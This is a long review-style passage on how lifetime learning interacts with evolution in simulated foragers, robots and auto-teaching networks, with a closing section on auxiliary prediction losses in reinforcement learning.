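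Both populations can reach the same peak because an unmutated member of either one has its best score at E. The average is higher with learning because mutants end up closer to E. The flat areas of the fitness surface help explain why the foragers' peak stayed the same even though the program mutated every agent. Some offspring have mutations that change none of their important actions, so they do about as well as their parents with or without learning. These offspring set the peak, while the more damaged ones lower the average.

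This combination needs both the displacement from E and mutation. If the population stayed at E, learning would help a mutant only if d were small, and the foragers that evolved without learning show how harmful learning can be in that case. Without mutation, the displaced population would only return to E, where a population without learning would already be.

The model also accounts for the experiment with the anticlockwise angle. If an agent born near G* learns towards a new target L′, it ends up at

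E + d(L′ − L) + (1 − d)m

Its damage from mutation still shrinks, but it misses E by an extra d(L′ − L). If the new target is far from the old one, this error can easily outweigh the benefit.

Nolfi came close to this account in his later work. Nolfi and Floreano use Harvey's diagram, in which A is the best point for foraging and C is the best point for prediction. They argue that a learning population settles on the side of A away from C, rather than on A itself, so that agents spend most of their lives near A as they move towards C. This is the same displacement as in G*, and the elite agents that foraged better after learning support it. But the displacement alone doesn't explain why learners should do better on average than a population that settles on A and stays there. Explaining that also requires the shrinking of mutations.

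The simplified model agrees with the direction of every change in the table, as long as d is large enough for learning to harm mutants of agents born at E. In that case, the model predicts that learning hurts agents from the non-learning populations and helps agents from the learning populations, whether or not they are mutated.

The sizes of the changes are a harder test. Suppose an agent loses the same amount of food for each unit of distance from E, and a typical mutation moves it by one unit. The two losses from mutation, 323 tokens without learning and 240 with it, then give a d of about 0.26. The loss of 432 tokens when unmutated agents learned for the first time puts L about 5.2 units from E. These calculations use five of the eight averages in the table, leaving three to check.

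| Agents tested | Food calculated from the model | Food measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants of agents evolved without learning, learning on | 180 | 192 |
| Elite agents evolved with learning, learning off | 65 | 490 |
| Mutants of those agents, learning off | 0 | 315 |

The first figure fits well, but the other two are far too low, and changing the assumed relation between distance and food wouldn't fix this. An agent that is born at E and learns ends up at a distance of dD from E, where D is the distance from E to L. An agent that is born at G* and doesn't learn stays at a distance of dD/(1 − d), which is always greater. If food falls with distance, the agents evolved with learning should therefore eat less with learning off than the other group eats with it on. Instead, they ate about twice as much, 490 tokens against 242.

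Part of the mismatch probably comes from when the agents are scored. Harvey's individuals are scored only after they take one learning step, so being born far from E does not lower their score. The foragers eat from their first move, so an agent born as far away as the model requires would miss a lot of food early in life. Selection should therefore keep the foragers closer to the peak.

The fixed target L is a bigger simplification. Every individual in the model moves towards the same point and covers the same fraction of the distance. In a real network, the direction and size of each learning step depend on the starting weights and on what the agent senses. Selection can therefore favour prediction weights that make learning less disruptive or point it in a more useful direction, without changing how the agent forages at birth. An agent would then need much less displacement to benefit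 from learning, which fits the 490 tokens that the elite agents ate with learning off.

Randomizing the agents' prediction weights could show how much of the gain comes from displacement and how much from a better learning path. An experimenter could take the elite agents that evolved with learning, replace only their 14 prediction weights with random ones of a similar size, and mutate the agents as before. With learning off, the elite agents would forage exactly as they did before the replacement. If learning still raised their mutants' food intake, the position of the shared weights would be enough to explain much of the benefit. If learning now lowered it, the benefit would depend on prediction weights that selection had fitted to the rest of the network.

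## Does the effect appear with other tasks, worlds and learning rules?

Learning raised average fitness in simulations with other learning tasks, but Nayak and Fox found no overall gain when they replaced the grid with a continuous world and simulated robots. Most other studies that combine evolution with learning can't show how general the effect is, because their agents learn the same task that selection rewards. A proper test needs a learning task that differs from the one selection rewards, offspring that inherit none of the learned changes, and a comparison population that doesn't learn.

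### Learning tasks unrelated to selection

In 1992, Parisi, Nolfi and Cecconi published simulations in which the learning task had no evident connection to the selection task. Nolfi and Floreano write that the results were of the same type as with prediction, and Carse and Oreland cite the paper as another case in which the average rose but the peak didn't change. Both accounts omit what the networks learned and how much the average rose, so they don't show whether prediction works better than an unrelated task.

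The 1992 result suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on learning to predict. Learning an unrelated task teaches an agent nothing about how its moves change the position of food, so that knowledge can't be what raised the average in those simulations. It could still add to the benefit when agents do learn to predict. To find out, a researcher would have to compare several learning tasks in the same world, with learning rates chosen so that each task changes the shared weights by about the same amount.

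Dynamic correlation could still explain the result, even though Nolfi and Floreano call the tasks "uncorrelated". Two tasks can be unrelated overall and still be dynamically correlated in some regions of weight space. If the foragers had to learn to report whether the two digits of their planned action were the same, backpropagation would change the weights into the hidden units. This would improve foraging from some starting weights and harm it from others. Selection could then favour the starting weights from which foraging improved, as long as later generations learned the same task.

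When the task changed in every generation, Stone's linear networks evolved more slowly than networks that didn't learn at all. Harvey's 1997 model, in which an individual moves a fraction d of the way towards a target, helps explain this. Selection can shift the innate numbers to compensate for the movement if the target stays the same, but if the target varies, selection can compensate only for the target's average position.

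Suppose that mutation displaces an individual by a distance r, and that the targets typically lie a distance S from their average position. Once selection has compensated for the average, the individual's mean squared distance from the best list after learning is

(1 − d)²r² + d²S²

Without learning it would be r², so learning helps only if

S² < r²(2 − d)/d

Learning helps as long as S is less than about 4.4 times r when d = 0.1, or about 1.1 times r when d = 0.9. Stone's networks had small mutations and learned their associations completely, the combination for which learning helps over the narrowest range of variation in the target.

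Learning probably helps evolution only if the learning task stays much the same from one generation to the next. Prediction in the grid world meets this condition, since a right turn changes the angle to the food in the same way for every generation. Nolfi and Floreano therefore go too far when they conclude that learning has a positive effect on evolution "apparently, independently from what the learning task is".

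The agents might not need a learning task at all. Replacing backpropagation with random weight changes of the same size could test this. If the gain depends on selection preparing agents for the weight changes, it should disappear, because selection can't prepare them for changes in an unpredictable direction. If Carse and Oreland's threshold explanation is right, some of the gain should remain, because random changes would also lower the scores of agents whose action outputs lie close to 0.5.

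### Simulated robots in a continuous world

Nayak and Fox's 2003 student project kept the two tasks of the 1994 study but changed almost everything else. They simulated a Pioneer wheeled robot in a circular arena with a radius of about four metres. The robot used a gripper to collect sixteen pucks, which served as food. It used sonar to sense distances in three directions, and it also sensed the distance to the nearest puck and whether that puck was to the left, centre or right. Its network had to predict all seven readings, while the grid foragers predicted only two. The network also received a copy of its hidden activations from the previous time step, which gave it a short memory.

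| | Grid foragers | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per generation | 100 | 20 |
| Length of a life | 5,000 actions | About 1,720 time steps |
| Selection | The top 20 leave five offspring each | Robots that eat more are more likely to reproduce |
| Movement | One of four actions | Continuous values for moving and turning |
| Runs per condition | 10 in the 1994 study, 20 in the replication | 1 |

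Over the 50 generations, the average number of pucks eaten did not differ significantly between the learning and non-learning populations. The best robot in each generation ate 10.1 pucks on average without learning and 8.9 with it. Nayak and Fox report that this difference was statistically significant, but their test treats the 50 generations of a single run as 50 independent results. A lucky mutation can raise the peak for many generations in a row, so the test overstates the evidence that learning lowered peak fitness.

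Nayak and Fox also write that the learning robots had a slightly higher average for the first 40 generations and fell behind in the last ten. Their statistics for both periods contain errors. For the first 40 generations, they give a t value of 0.433 and a p value below 0.001, but with their sample size that t value gives a p value of about 0.67, so it isn't evidence of a difference. For the last ten, they give averages of 7.30 pucks with learning and 4.61 without, which contradicts what they say in the same sentence. They probably swapped the two numbers, since they also describe a large late increase in the non-learning population.

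A software bug also stopped the program every 10 to 15 hours or so, and Nayak and Fox had to restart it each time from saved weights. They say they would have liked to run more generations and repeat the whole experiment.

Nayak and Fox explain the change of lead by how the robots moved. Almost all the successful ones drove around the arena in irregular circles and ate the pucks they ran into. A robot with fixed weights may keep driving around the same circle, while learning changes the circle's radius and brings the robot to new pucks. In the later generations, some non-learning robots did better by turning on the spot until they faced a puck, then driving towards it in a curve and backing up now and then to keep it in view. Nayak and Fox suggest that the learning population couldn't evolve such a reliable strategy because the robots' weights never stopped changing.

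This is plausible, but the grid foragers' weights never stopped changing either, and the best learners among them ate as much as the best non-learners. There was only one run of each kind, so the non-learning robots may have found the better strategy by luck.

The robots also differed from the grid foragers in how they learned to predict. In both populations, prediction error fell for about 200 time steps and then levelled off. Later generations of the learning population reduced the error no faster than earlier ones, so they showed no inherited readiness to learn. When Nayak and Fox let robots from the non-learning population learn, their error levelled off at a lower value than that of robots from the learning population.

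However, the robots were not all learning from the same examples. One robot from generation 30 got stuck against a wall, and its error fell sharply because its sensor readings stopped changing. A robot that keeps a puck in view may similarly have an easier time predicting than one that drives in circles. The non-learning population's lower error could therefore come from how its robots behaved, even if they were no better at learning.

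Nayak and Fox took the best robot from the final generation of each population and ran it five times with learning and five times without. Each robot ate far more pucks under the condition its ancestors had evolved in, which agrees well with Carse and Oreland's tests of elite foragers. The robot from the learning population had come to depend on learning to predict, although its population had gained no clear advantage from it. The test used only two robots, but it suggests that a population can adapt to learning without becoming any better at finding food.

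### Studies in which agents learn the selected task

*Learning and Evolution: Factors Influencing an Effective Combination* (Pagliuca, 2024) compared evolution with and without learning in five domains. The tasks were to design a circuit that checks whether a five-digit binary input contains an even number of ones, balance two poles on a moving cart, minimize three mathematical functions, and control robots in two foraging tasks, one of them social. Learning improved the results when agents interacted little or not at all with an environment and conditions stayed constant throughout evolution. It did not help with the robots or the mathematical functions. Since the functions involve no environment, a lack of interaction isn't enough to make learning useful.

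The robot results aren't evidence against the forager findings, because Pagliuca means something different by learning. The program makes random changes to a solution, tests them on the same task used for selection, and keeps those that improve the score. Offspring then inherit the improvements, so inheritance is Lamarckian. The study therefore doesn't test whether learning a different task can raise fitness when offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

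Pagliuca also gave each method the same number of evaluation steps, which is a harder test for learning. For the circuits the limit was 100 million steps, enough to test about three million circuits on all 32 possible inputs. Every change tried during learning uses up some of these steps, so learning has to achieve more with them than evolution would have. The foragers' learning needs extra computation but no extra lives, because they learn from what they sense while looking for food.

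Learning from the selection task has another disadvantage when scores depend on luck. In Pagliuca's robot foraging task, food reappears at a random place after the robot eats it, so the program may keep a useless change to the network that scored well by chance. Prediction learning isn't open to this particular error because it doesn't use the food score, but it also can't detect when it has made an agent worse at finding food.

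*How learning can change the course of evolution* (2019) presents another model in which the two tasks overlap. Its agents live among food sources that change with the seasons, and they can both evolve and learn trade-offs between types of food. Learning affected which innate traits evolved, and these could differ from the traits that agents learned. Similarly, the foragers that learned to predict evolved starting weights from which learning would improve their foraging. But learning in the 2019 model already serves foraging, so the model can't show whether learning something else would help.

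Recent work has also produced networks that inherit a readiness to learn. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained every network briefly in each generation and selected those that performed best after training. Offspring inherited mutated copies of their parents' untrained weights, as the foragers did. In one experiment, the networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still performed badly before training, but they reached a set standard in 148 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

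This resembles the foragers' inherited readiness to learn to predict. But selection in Midler and Vazquez's model directly rewarded performance on the task that the networks learned, so it favoured readiness to learn. Mayley's argument about the fitness penalty for learning would also lead us to expect the networks' poor performance before training. The program scored them only after training, so starting badly did not lower their scores.

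It is also unclear how much of the faster learning came from selection. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and mutation added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight every generation. Without selection, this noise would build up over 4,000 generations to a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63, roughly eleven times the initial standard deviation. Larger weights at the start of training can change how quickly backpropagation works, even if selection hasn't arranged them usefully. Mutating a network for 4,000 generations without selection and then training it would show how much of the improvement comes from the noise alone.

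A reviewer for eLife, which published the study as a reviewed preprint, asked for a similar comparison in which the program alternates short periods of training with random noise. The journal rated the evidence incomplete. Another reviewer questioned whether the method was new and pointed out that its results probably depend heavily on how much training each generation receives.

Some learning rules have no separate task. In a 1996 experiment described by Nolfi and Floreano, Floreano and Mondada evolved a small wheeled robot to drive fast while avoiding walls. Its genes specified a Hebbian learning rule for each connection instead of a weight. Hebbian rules change a connection according to the activity of the two units it joins. Each robot started with small random weights, yet the best ones could drive forward without getting stuck after fewer than ten updates. Evolution can therefore produce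 robots that depend entirely on learning during life. But the experiment provides little evidence about learning a task that differs from fitness, because the rules had no target of their own and evolution selected them for the driving they produced.

### Conditions for a higher average

The forager populations differed only after mutation, so learning can raise the average as it did there only if mutation does considerable harm. The elite foragers that evolved without learning lost nearly half their food when mutated, which left a lot for learning to recover. If mutation had reduced their food by only ten tokens, learning could have recovered at most ten. In Harvey's model, too, mutations half as large leave half as much damage for learning to repair.

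Selection also has to be strong enough to adapt the starting weights to the effects of learning. If a robot's chance of reproducing were proportional to the number of pucks it ate, a robot that ate twice the average would leave only about two offspring, whereas each parent in the grid world left five. In a population of 20, chance could easily wipe out such a small advantage. Nayak and Fox don't say exactly how a robot's chance of reproducing depended on its score, so weak selection is only a possible reason for their result.

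The right amount of learning is harder to determine. In Harvey's model, a larger d repairs more of the damage from mutation but puts the best starting point further from the best weights. If the learning target is 3 units from the best weights, the best starting point is 0.33 units away with d = 0.1, 3 units away with d = 0.5, and 27 units away with d = 0.9. Foragers that started that far from good weights would miss a lot of food, because their scores count from birth, unlike those of Harvey's individuals. Pagliuca also found that the length of learning has to suit the task, even when agents learn exactly what selection rewards.

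In the journal version of the replication, Carse (2000) points out that many related simulations also round continuous outputs to discrete actions. If rounding causes the effect, these simulations would all tend to show it, and their agreement would be weak evidence about agents that move continuously. But learning also raised the average in Harvey's model, which has no actions to round, so rounding is not necessary for a higher average. It may still account for part of the foragers' gain.

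Rounding probably matters more for the lack of change in peak fitness, because it lets some mutated agents behave exactly like their parents. With continuous movement, almost every mutation changes an agent's behaviour slightly, so learning that reduces the damage should help the best agents as well as the average ones. Nayak and Fox's robots moved continuously, yet learning raised neither their average nor their peak fitness. The robots also evolved in a smaller population, probably under weaker selection, and had more to predict. Nayak and Fox ran each condition only once, so we can't tell from their result which of these differences mattered, if any.

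## What does evolution choose when it sets the learning target itself?

Nolfi, Elman and Parisi chose the foragers' learning task themselves, so evolution could only adapt the innate weights to it. In networks that Nolfi and Parisi introduced in 1993, the learning target evolved too. These targets often differ from the behaviour that selection rewards, because selection favours any target that leads to a high score over an agent's life. They can also become harmful when an agent lives longer than its ancestors did.

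### Networks that inherit a teacher

Nolfi and Parisi's auto-teaching network has a standard part, whose outputs move the agent, and a teaching part, whose outputs serve as the correct answers for the standard part. They reasoned that organisms in nature have no outside teacher, so their goals have to come from within, as Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters (2008) explain in *An Examination of Hypotheses Regarding Learning and Evolution*.

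The 1993 agents lived in a grid world much like that of the 1994 foragers. Robinson and Bullinaria, in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, describe the network, and one time step runs roughly as follows:

1. The network receives the direction and distance of the nearest food.
2. The standard part computes the action outputs, and the teaching part computes a target for each of them from the same inputs.
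3. The agent moves according to the action outputs.
4. The program compares each action output with its target and changes the standard weights by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
5. The teaching weights stay the same for life.

The weights change by the same formula as in prediction learning, but the target is a number computed from inherited weights instead of what the agent senses after moving. The error therefore contains no information about whether the move was good.

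Robinson and Bullinaria report that the 1993 auto-teaching foragers did better than foragers whose evolved weights stayed fixed for life. At the same conference, however, Williams and Bounds reported that, on a similar task, networks without a hidden layer did better than multi-layer auto-teaching networks. With suitable inputs, finding food is linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to choose each action. A hidden layer then gives evolution more weights to set without making better foraging possible.

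The disadvantage of auto-teaching networks must come from the difficulty of finding good weights, because evolution has more weights to find. If the teaching part is an exact copy of the standard part, every target equals the output, so the error is zero and the agent never learns. Any fixed network therefore has an auto-teaching equivalent that behaves identically, and the best auto-teaching network can't be worse than the best fixed network with the same layers.

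Harvey's model, in which an individual moves a fraction d of the way towards a target, suggests one way that an inherited target could still raise the average. Suppose that the standard and teaching weights both evolve to the best list, E, and that mutation then displaces them by m and m′. After learning, the individual is at

E + (1 − d)m + d·m′

Learning has averaged two damaged copies of the same list. If the copies' displacements from E are independent and have the same typical length, r, the mean squared distance to E falls from r² to ((1 − d)² + d²)r², or r²/2 when d = 0.5. This gain would be large only where mutation does a lot of harm.

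Mutation did little harm in Robinson and Bullinaria's own simulations, because only one offspring in a hundred had a mutation, and it changed a single gene. Their agents lived on a 20-by-20 grid where food appeared only in summer, so they had to bury some to survive the winter. Fitness was survival time. When the agents could sense the season and their energy level as well as the nearest food, auto-teaching gave no significant advantage across 20 runs.

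When the agents could sense only the position of the food, auto-teaching helped them live longer. An agent with a fixed network always does the same thing when it stands on food, so these agents evolved to eat everything they found and starved soon after summer ended, at about 410 days. The auto-teaching agents lived about 450 days on average. They buried food early in life, and the slow change in their weights from learning in effect served as a clock that switched them to eating it later.

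This clock worked only once. When Robinson and Bullinaria let each standard weight evolve its own learning rate, agents began to switch repeatedly between burying and eating. Many survived for the full 5,000 days of the simulation, more than eight years. Robinson and Bullinaria point out that a fixed network with a built-in timer might do just as well, so the result shows that evolved targets can help agents that can't otherwise keep track of time.

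*Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019), a later study, also reports a benefit. Its agents competed for food in a shared world, and the combination of evolution and self-teaching outperformed either one alone.

### Robots in dark and bright arenas

An inherited teacher should be more useful when agents are born into environments that vary unpredictably. Nolfi and Parisi (1996), in *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks*, tested this with a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, in an arena of 60 by 20 centimetres. The robot had to reach a target area two centimetres across that it could not sense, so it did best by exploring as much of the arena as possible without hitting the walls. Its infrared sensors detected bright walls from about six centimetres away but dark walls from only one, so a robot in an arena with dark walls had to react to much weaker signals.

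The network had no hidden layer, so its four sensory inputs fed directly into two motor outputs and two teaching outputs. Nolfi and Floreano report that the learning robots outperformed robots with fixed weights, and that each robot did better in the kind of arena where it had learned, dark or bright, than in the other. The same teaching weights could produce different teaching outputs in the two arenas because the sensory inputs differed. The average sensor activation for the best robots was 0.11 in the dark arena and 0.24 in the bright one.

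The learning robots also influenced what they learned from. At birth, they moved in ways that made their sensor readings differ more between the two arenas than those of non-learning robots did. Selection had favoured early behaviour that produced useful input for the learning rule, even though the newborn learners explored less well than the non-learners.

The robots needed both evolved teaching weights and evolved standard weights to perform well after learning. When Nolfi and Parisi let the teaching outputs drive the robots directly, performance fell significantly, which suggests that the teaching part had not simply evolved to produce the right behaviour for the standard part to copy. Robots with evolved teaching weights but random standard weights explored poorly all their lives, even though learning still reduced the difference between their outputs and targets. When the teaching weights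 were random and the standard weights were evolved, learning destroyed whatever ability the robots had at birth.

The evolved targets were therefore useful only to robots that started from the matching innate weights. The 1994 foragers depended on their learning task in a similar way, since the anticlockwise version harmed them, but their task was fixed and only their innate weights could evolve.

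The advantage has been hard to reproduce. In a student project, Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters used a simulated Pioneer robot in a larger arena and found no significant benefit from self-teaching in either light condition. They also changed the sensor ranges, the population size and how often the robots learned, among other things, so this is weak evidence against the original result. Their learning robots behaved more and more erratically during their lives, a problem that also appeared in another replication.

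### Why a good target can be a wrong answer

Nolfi and Parisi (1994), in *Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses*, used evolution to select learning targets for networks that move about in an environment. They found that a target different from the desired output was better at producing that output, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the best target is the desired output itself.

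They explain this by two effects of a target. It pulls the network's output towards itself, and it changes how the agent behaves, which changes the inputs the agent learns from next. A target equal to X is ideal for the first effect, but another target may lead the agent into situations where it learns more. The evolved targets appeared to be a compromise between the two effects.

A made-up example shows how a wrong target can help. A robot should drive at 0.6 of its top speed, but it starts life at 0.3, in a hollow that it can leave only at 0.5 or faster. Inside the hollow, it senses nothing that it could learn to steer by. Each learning step closes a tenth of the gap between its speed and the target. The robot needs eleven steps to leave the hollow with the correct target of 0.6 but only four with a target of 0.9, so the wrong target lets it start gaining useful experience sooner.

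The exaggerated target becomes a drawback once the robot is out of the hollow, because its speed will keep rising towards 0.9. The robot would do best to learn from a target of 0.9 until it was out and from 0.6 afterwards. Nolfi and Parisi found a similar sequence when they let the evolved targets change during learning. The early targets mostly served to change the agent's experience, and the later ones to bring its output to the desired value.

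Evolution could not choose the learning target for the 1994 foragers, because the correct prediction was whatever sensory input came next. It could still influence what a forager experienced, through the innate weights that determined its early movements and how learning changed them.

### Lives longer than selection tested

Auto-teaching robots can do well for exactly as long as their fitness is measured and then fail. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag found this in *Robustness in the long run*, when they simulated the Khepera experiment with wall colours that alternated between generations. During evolution, each robot lived for ten epochs of at most 500 time steps. An epoch ended early if the robot reached the target or hit a wall. Reaching the target earned more points the sooner it happened, and hitting a wall earned none.

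Scores varied so much with the starting positions that Godzik and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original results, although their fitness curves looked similar. They then let the best robots from 11 runs keep running and learning for 1,000 epochs. On average, the robots hit a wall in about 400 of those epochs. The best robot had no crashes in the first 300 epochs and 142 in total, while a more typical one began to crash immediately after the tenth epoch.

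Godzik and colleagues attribute the limit to selection. A robot's score depends only on what it does in its first ten epochs, so evolution can favour teaching weights that work for those ten epochs, whatever behaviour they cause afterwards.

The learning rule makes such a failure likely. In a network without a hidden layer, the standard weights w connect the inputs x to one motor output, and the teaching weights W connect the same inputs to its target. The target exceeds the output whenever W · x is larger than w · x. Learning then moves w in the direction of x, and it moves w in the opposite direction when the target is lower. In both cases, a small step brings w closer to W. A robot that lives long enough therefore drives more and more like its teaching part, at least for the inputs it meets often. Nolfi and Parisi had already found that the teaching part drove the robot poorly.

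During the ten epochs that counted towards fitness, the robots were still moving from w to W, and selection had favoured good behaviour along the way. Learning continued after those epochs because the error reached zero only when the robot had become a copy of its teacher. The simplest remedy is to select over longer lives, but Godzik and colleagues call a tenfold increase totally unrealistic. A longer test would also only delay the point after which selection no longer acts on behaviour. More generally, selection adapts learning to lifespan. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, found that lifespan strongly affected which learning strategies evolved.

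### Prediction in place of an inherited teacher

Godzik and colleagues replaced the teaching part with a network that predicted the robot's four sensor values at the next time step. Its inputs were the motor commands and the hidden activations of the network that drove the robot. The program sent the prediction error back through all 101 weights, including those that led to the motors, whereas in the 1994 foragers the weights to the action outputs never changed during life.

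Fitness during evolution was about the same as with auto-teaching, but the robots behaved very differently when they ran for longer. In 8 of the 11 runs, the best robot never crashed in 1,000 epochs, with the walls changing colour every ten epochs. Godzik and colleagues ran these eight robots for up to 50,000 epochs, 5,000 times as long as the lives tested during selection, and still saw no crashes. The other three never hit white walls but began to hit dark ones after 700 to 800 epochs.

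| | Auto-teaching | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answer | Inherited weights | Next sensor values |
| When the error reaches zero | When the robot copies its teaching part | When its predictions are right |
| Behaviour over 1,000 epochs | About 400 crashes on average | No crashes in 8 of 11 runs |

The actual sensor readings give the robot a correct answer to learn from at every time step, however long it lives. Godzik and colleagues' preliminary checks suggested that the predictions were accurate most of the time. Far from any obstacle, for example, the sensor readings and the predictions were both close to zero, so the weights hardly changed. In the same place, an auto-teaching robot's weights would keep changing as long as its outputs differed from its teacher's.

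Some robots could also recover from harmful learning. After 100 epochs of learning among white walls, they crashed when the walls turned dark. As they kept learning to predict in the dark arena, they crashed less often, and not at all in the last 100 epochs. They had received no signal to avoid walls. Godzik and colleagues think this counts against Harvey's view that learning only corrects mutated weights, though they say they don't yet know how evolution made the recovery possible.

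The auto-teaching and predicting robots differ in network architecture as well as learning target. The auto-teaching robots had no hidden layer and about 20 weights, including biases, while the predicting robots had two hidden layers and 101 weights. Godzik and colleagues note that the large number of weights made behaviour change slowly, and that more complex networks without learning can evolve to be safe among walls of both colours. Some of the robustness could therefore come from the larger network. An experimenter could separate the effects of architecture and target by keeping the 101-weight network and training its four prediction outputs on targets from an inherited network instead of the sensors.

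A small prediction error also doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. A robot that spins in the middle of the arena can predict its sensors almost perfectly and never crash, but it will rarely find the target. The grid foragers might not be as stable as these robots. Their prediction errors never settle at zero, their foraging was already declining towards the end of the lives that selection tested, and Nolfi, Elman and Parisi reported no results for longer lives.

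### When the best reward is not fitness

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues show that the best objective for an agent to pursue during its lifetime can differ from fitness, even when fitness itself is available as an alternative. Evolution therefore need not favour the objective closest to fitness, and the differences described so far need not be side effects of crude networks. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward at each time step and learns to collect as much reward as it can.

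Their definition separates what the agent pursues from what counts as success. An agent that learns with reward function r in environment e produces a life history h, and a fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

The optimal reward is the reward function that gives its learner the highest average fitness across the environments the learner might be born into. The candidates include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the learner exactly when its fitness increases, so the optimal reward can never produce lower average fitness than the fitness-based one. This is true by definition, so the interesting question is how much higher the average fitness can be.

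It was enormous in one of their experiments. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 time steps on a three-by-three grid whose rows were corridors closed at the right-hand end. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only from the same cell. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate.

The bird learned a model of its world by counting how often each action in each situation had led to each result. It then chose the best action according to this model. The model's predictions depended only on the current observation and the action, so it could not represent that the worm was never where the bird had just looked. The model also predicted that any action the bird had not yet tried would change nothing.

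Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = β_F · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of time steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 for an action it has just taken there and approaches 1 for one it has not taken for a long time. The table gives average results over 200 simulated environments.

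| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird rewarded only for eating typically found about one worm in its life. Its model predicted food where it had eaten before, and it got stuck. Even random movement worked far better, because it kept the bird moving between corridors. The best reward made the bird explore systematically throughout its life. Repeating an action after ten time steps gave it a reward of 0.89, about six times the reward for having just eaten.

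The bird needed this reward because of its limits. By simple geometry, a bird with a perfect memory that went straight from each worm to the nearest unchecked corridor would need about 8.7 time steps per worm and eat roughly 1,150 in its life. Such a bird would gain nothing from a reward for exploring. The best reward made up for part of what the learner lacked, but even with it the learner ate only about a third as many worms.

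Limited time can have a similar effect. In another experiment, agents lived for 20,000 time steps in a world with two boxes that contained food only in the second half of the agents' lives. The best reward made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than other states of hunger, so agents practised on empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels on the opposite case, in which an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by trying to maximise its number of descendants.

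### What carries over to a prediction loss

The central point of the optimal-reward argument applies to losses, which are quantities that learning reduces, as well as to rewards. The value of a lifetime objective depends on how much fitness a particular learner achieves by following it, so an objective can be useful without resembling fitness. The foragers' loss was prediction error, which had the advantage that they could learn from it by backpropagation, as they could not have done from the amount of food they ate.

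The three designs differ in what the search can change. An agent's lifetime fitness Φ depends on its innate weights w₀ and its lifetime objective L. Singh and colleagues kept the learner fixed and searched for the best L. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi kept L fixed and let evolution search for the best w₀. In auto-teaching networks, evolution searches for both together.

An optimal reward can't be worse than the fitness-based one because the search compares them and keeps the better. The 1994 foragers had no such guarantee, because the experimenters picked their learning task and evolution could not reject it, even if no learning at all would have been better. An experimenter could change this by adding a gene that selects one of several learning tasks or none. If agents that learned to predict then took over the population, evolution would have chosen prediction over the alternatives, just as the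 search chooses an optimal reward.

The bird also improved in a way the foragers could not. It planned its moves to collect reward, so rewarding neglected actions sent it into neglected corridors. The foragers did not choose their moves to improve their predictions, and learning affected their movements only through the weights that the two tasks shared.

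## Does the result carry over to AI systems trained by gradient descent?

The foragers' gain in fitness does not carry over directly. It depended on mutations that harmed most offspring and on selection that fitted the starting weights to the learning task, and training by gradient descent normally involves neither. An added prediction task can still help an AI system with its main task, but for other reasons. The foraging result is also relevant to a dispute about AI risk, over whether human evolution shows that AI systems will pursue goals their developers never intended.

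### Prediction as an added loss

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward, which may be rare. If it has to cross a whole maze before it earns anything, it gets almost no guidance on the way. Researchers therefore often add an auxiliary loss, a second quantity for training to reduce alongside the main one:

L = L_main + λ · L_aux

λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the auxiliary task gives the agent something to learn from when rewards are sparse, and it can reduce overfitting.

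*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) described an early example, an agent that played a set of first-person 3D games called Labyrinth. Besides learning from reward, the agent learned to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. It also learned how to change each region of the image as much as possible, and it replayed recent experience to improve its estimates of future reward. All of these tasks shared the layers that processed the images. The agent never used its reward predictions to choose an action, so learning to predict affected its behavior only by changing its weights, as with the foragers.

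Over 13 Labyrinth levels, the agent averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for the same agent without the added tasks. It also reached the simpler agent's best score about ten times faster. These scores are averages over the three best runs at each point in training, so the added tasks improved the best agents, whereas learning to predict never improved the best foragers. The agent had no mutation damage to repair, and the added tasks probably helped it learn more useful features, as Jaderberg and colleagues suggest.

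The choice of added task made a large difference. On three of the levels, Jaderberg and colleagues tried an agent that learned to reconstruct the image it had just seen. It learned faster at first than an agent with no added task but finished with lower scores. They suspect it put too much effort into reconstructing irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view. Predicting how the image would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best.

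Recent results are just as mixed. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an agent that learned to predict its own internal representation of the next state. Learning to predict was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, perhaps because it helps only when the reward is uninformative. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested agents that had to keep track of a hidden state. On the easier tasks, a prediction loss added nothing and sometimes lowered the reward. On a harder one, the agents saw an extra symbol at every step, which revealed the hidden state a tenth of the time. Agents that only saw this symbol reached a reward of 0.90, and those that also learned to predict it reached 0.93, so most of the improvement came from seeing the symbol.

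### When the two losses conflict

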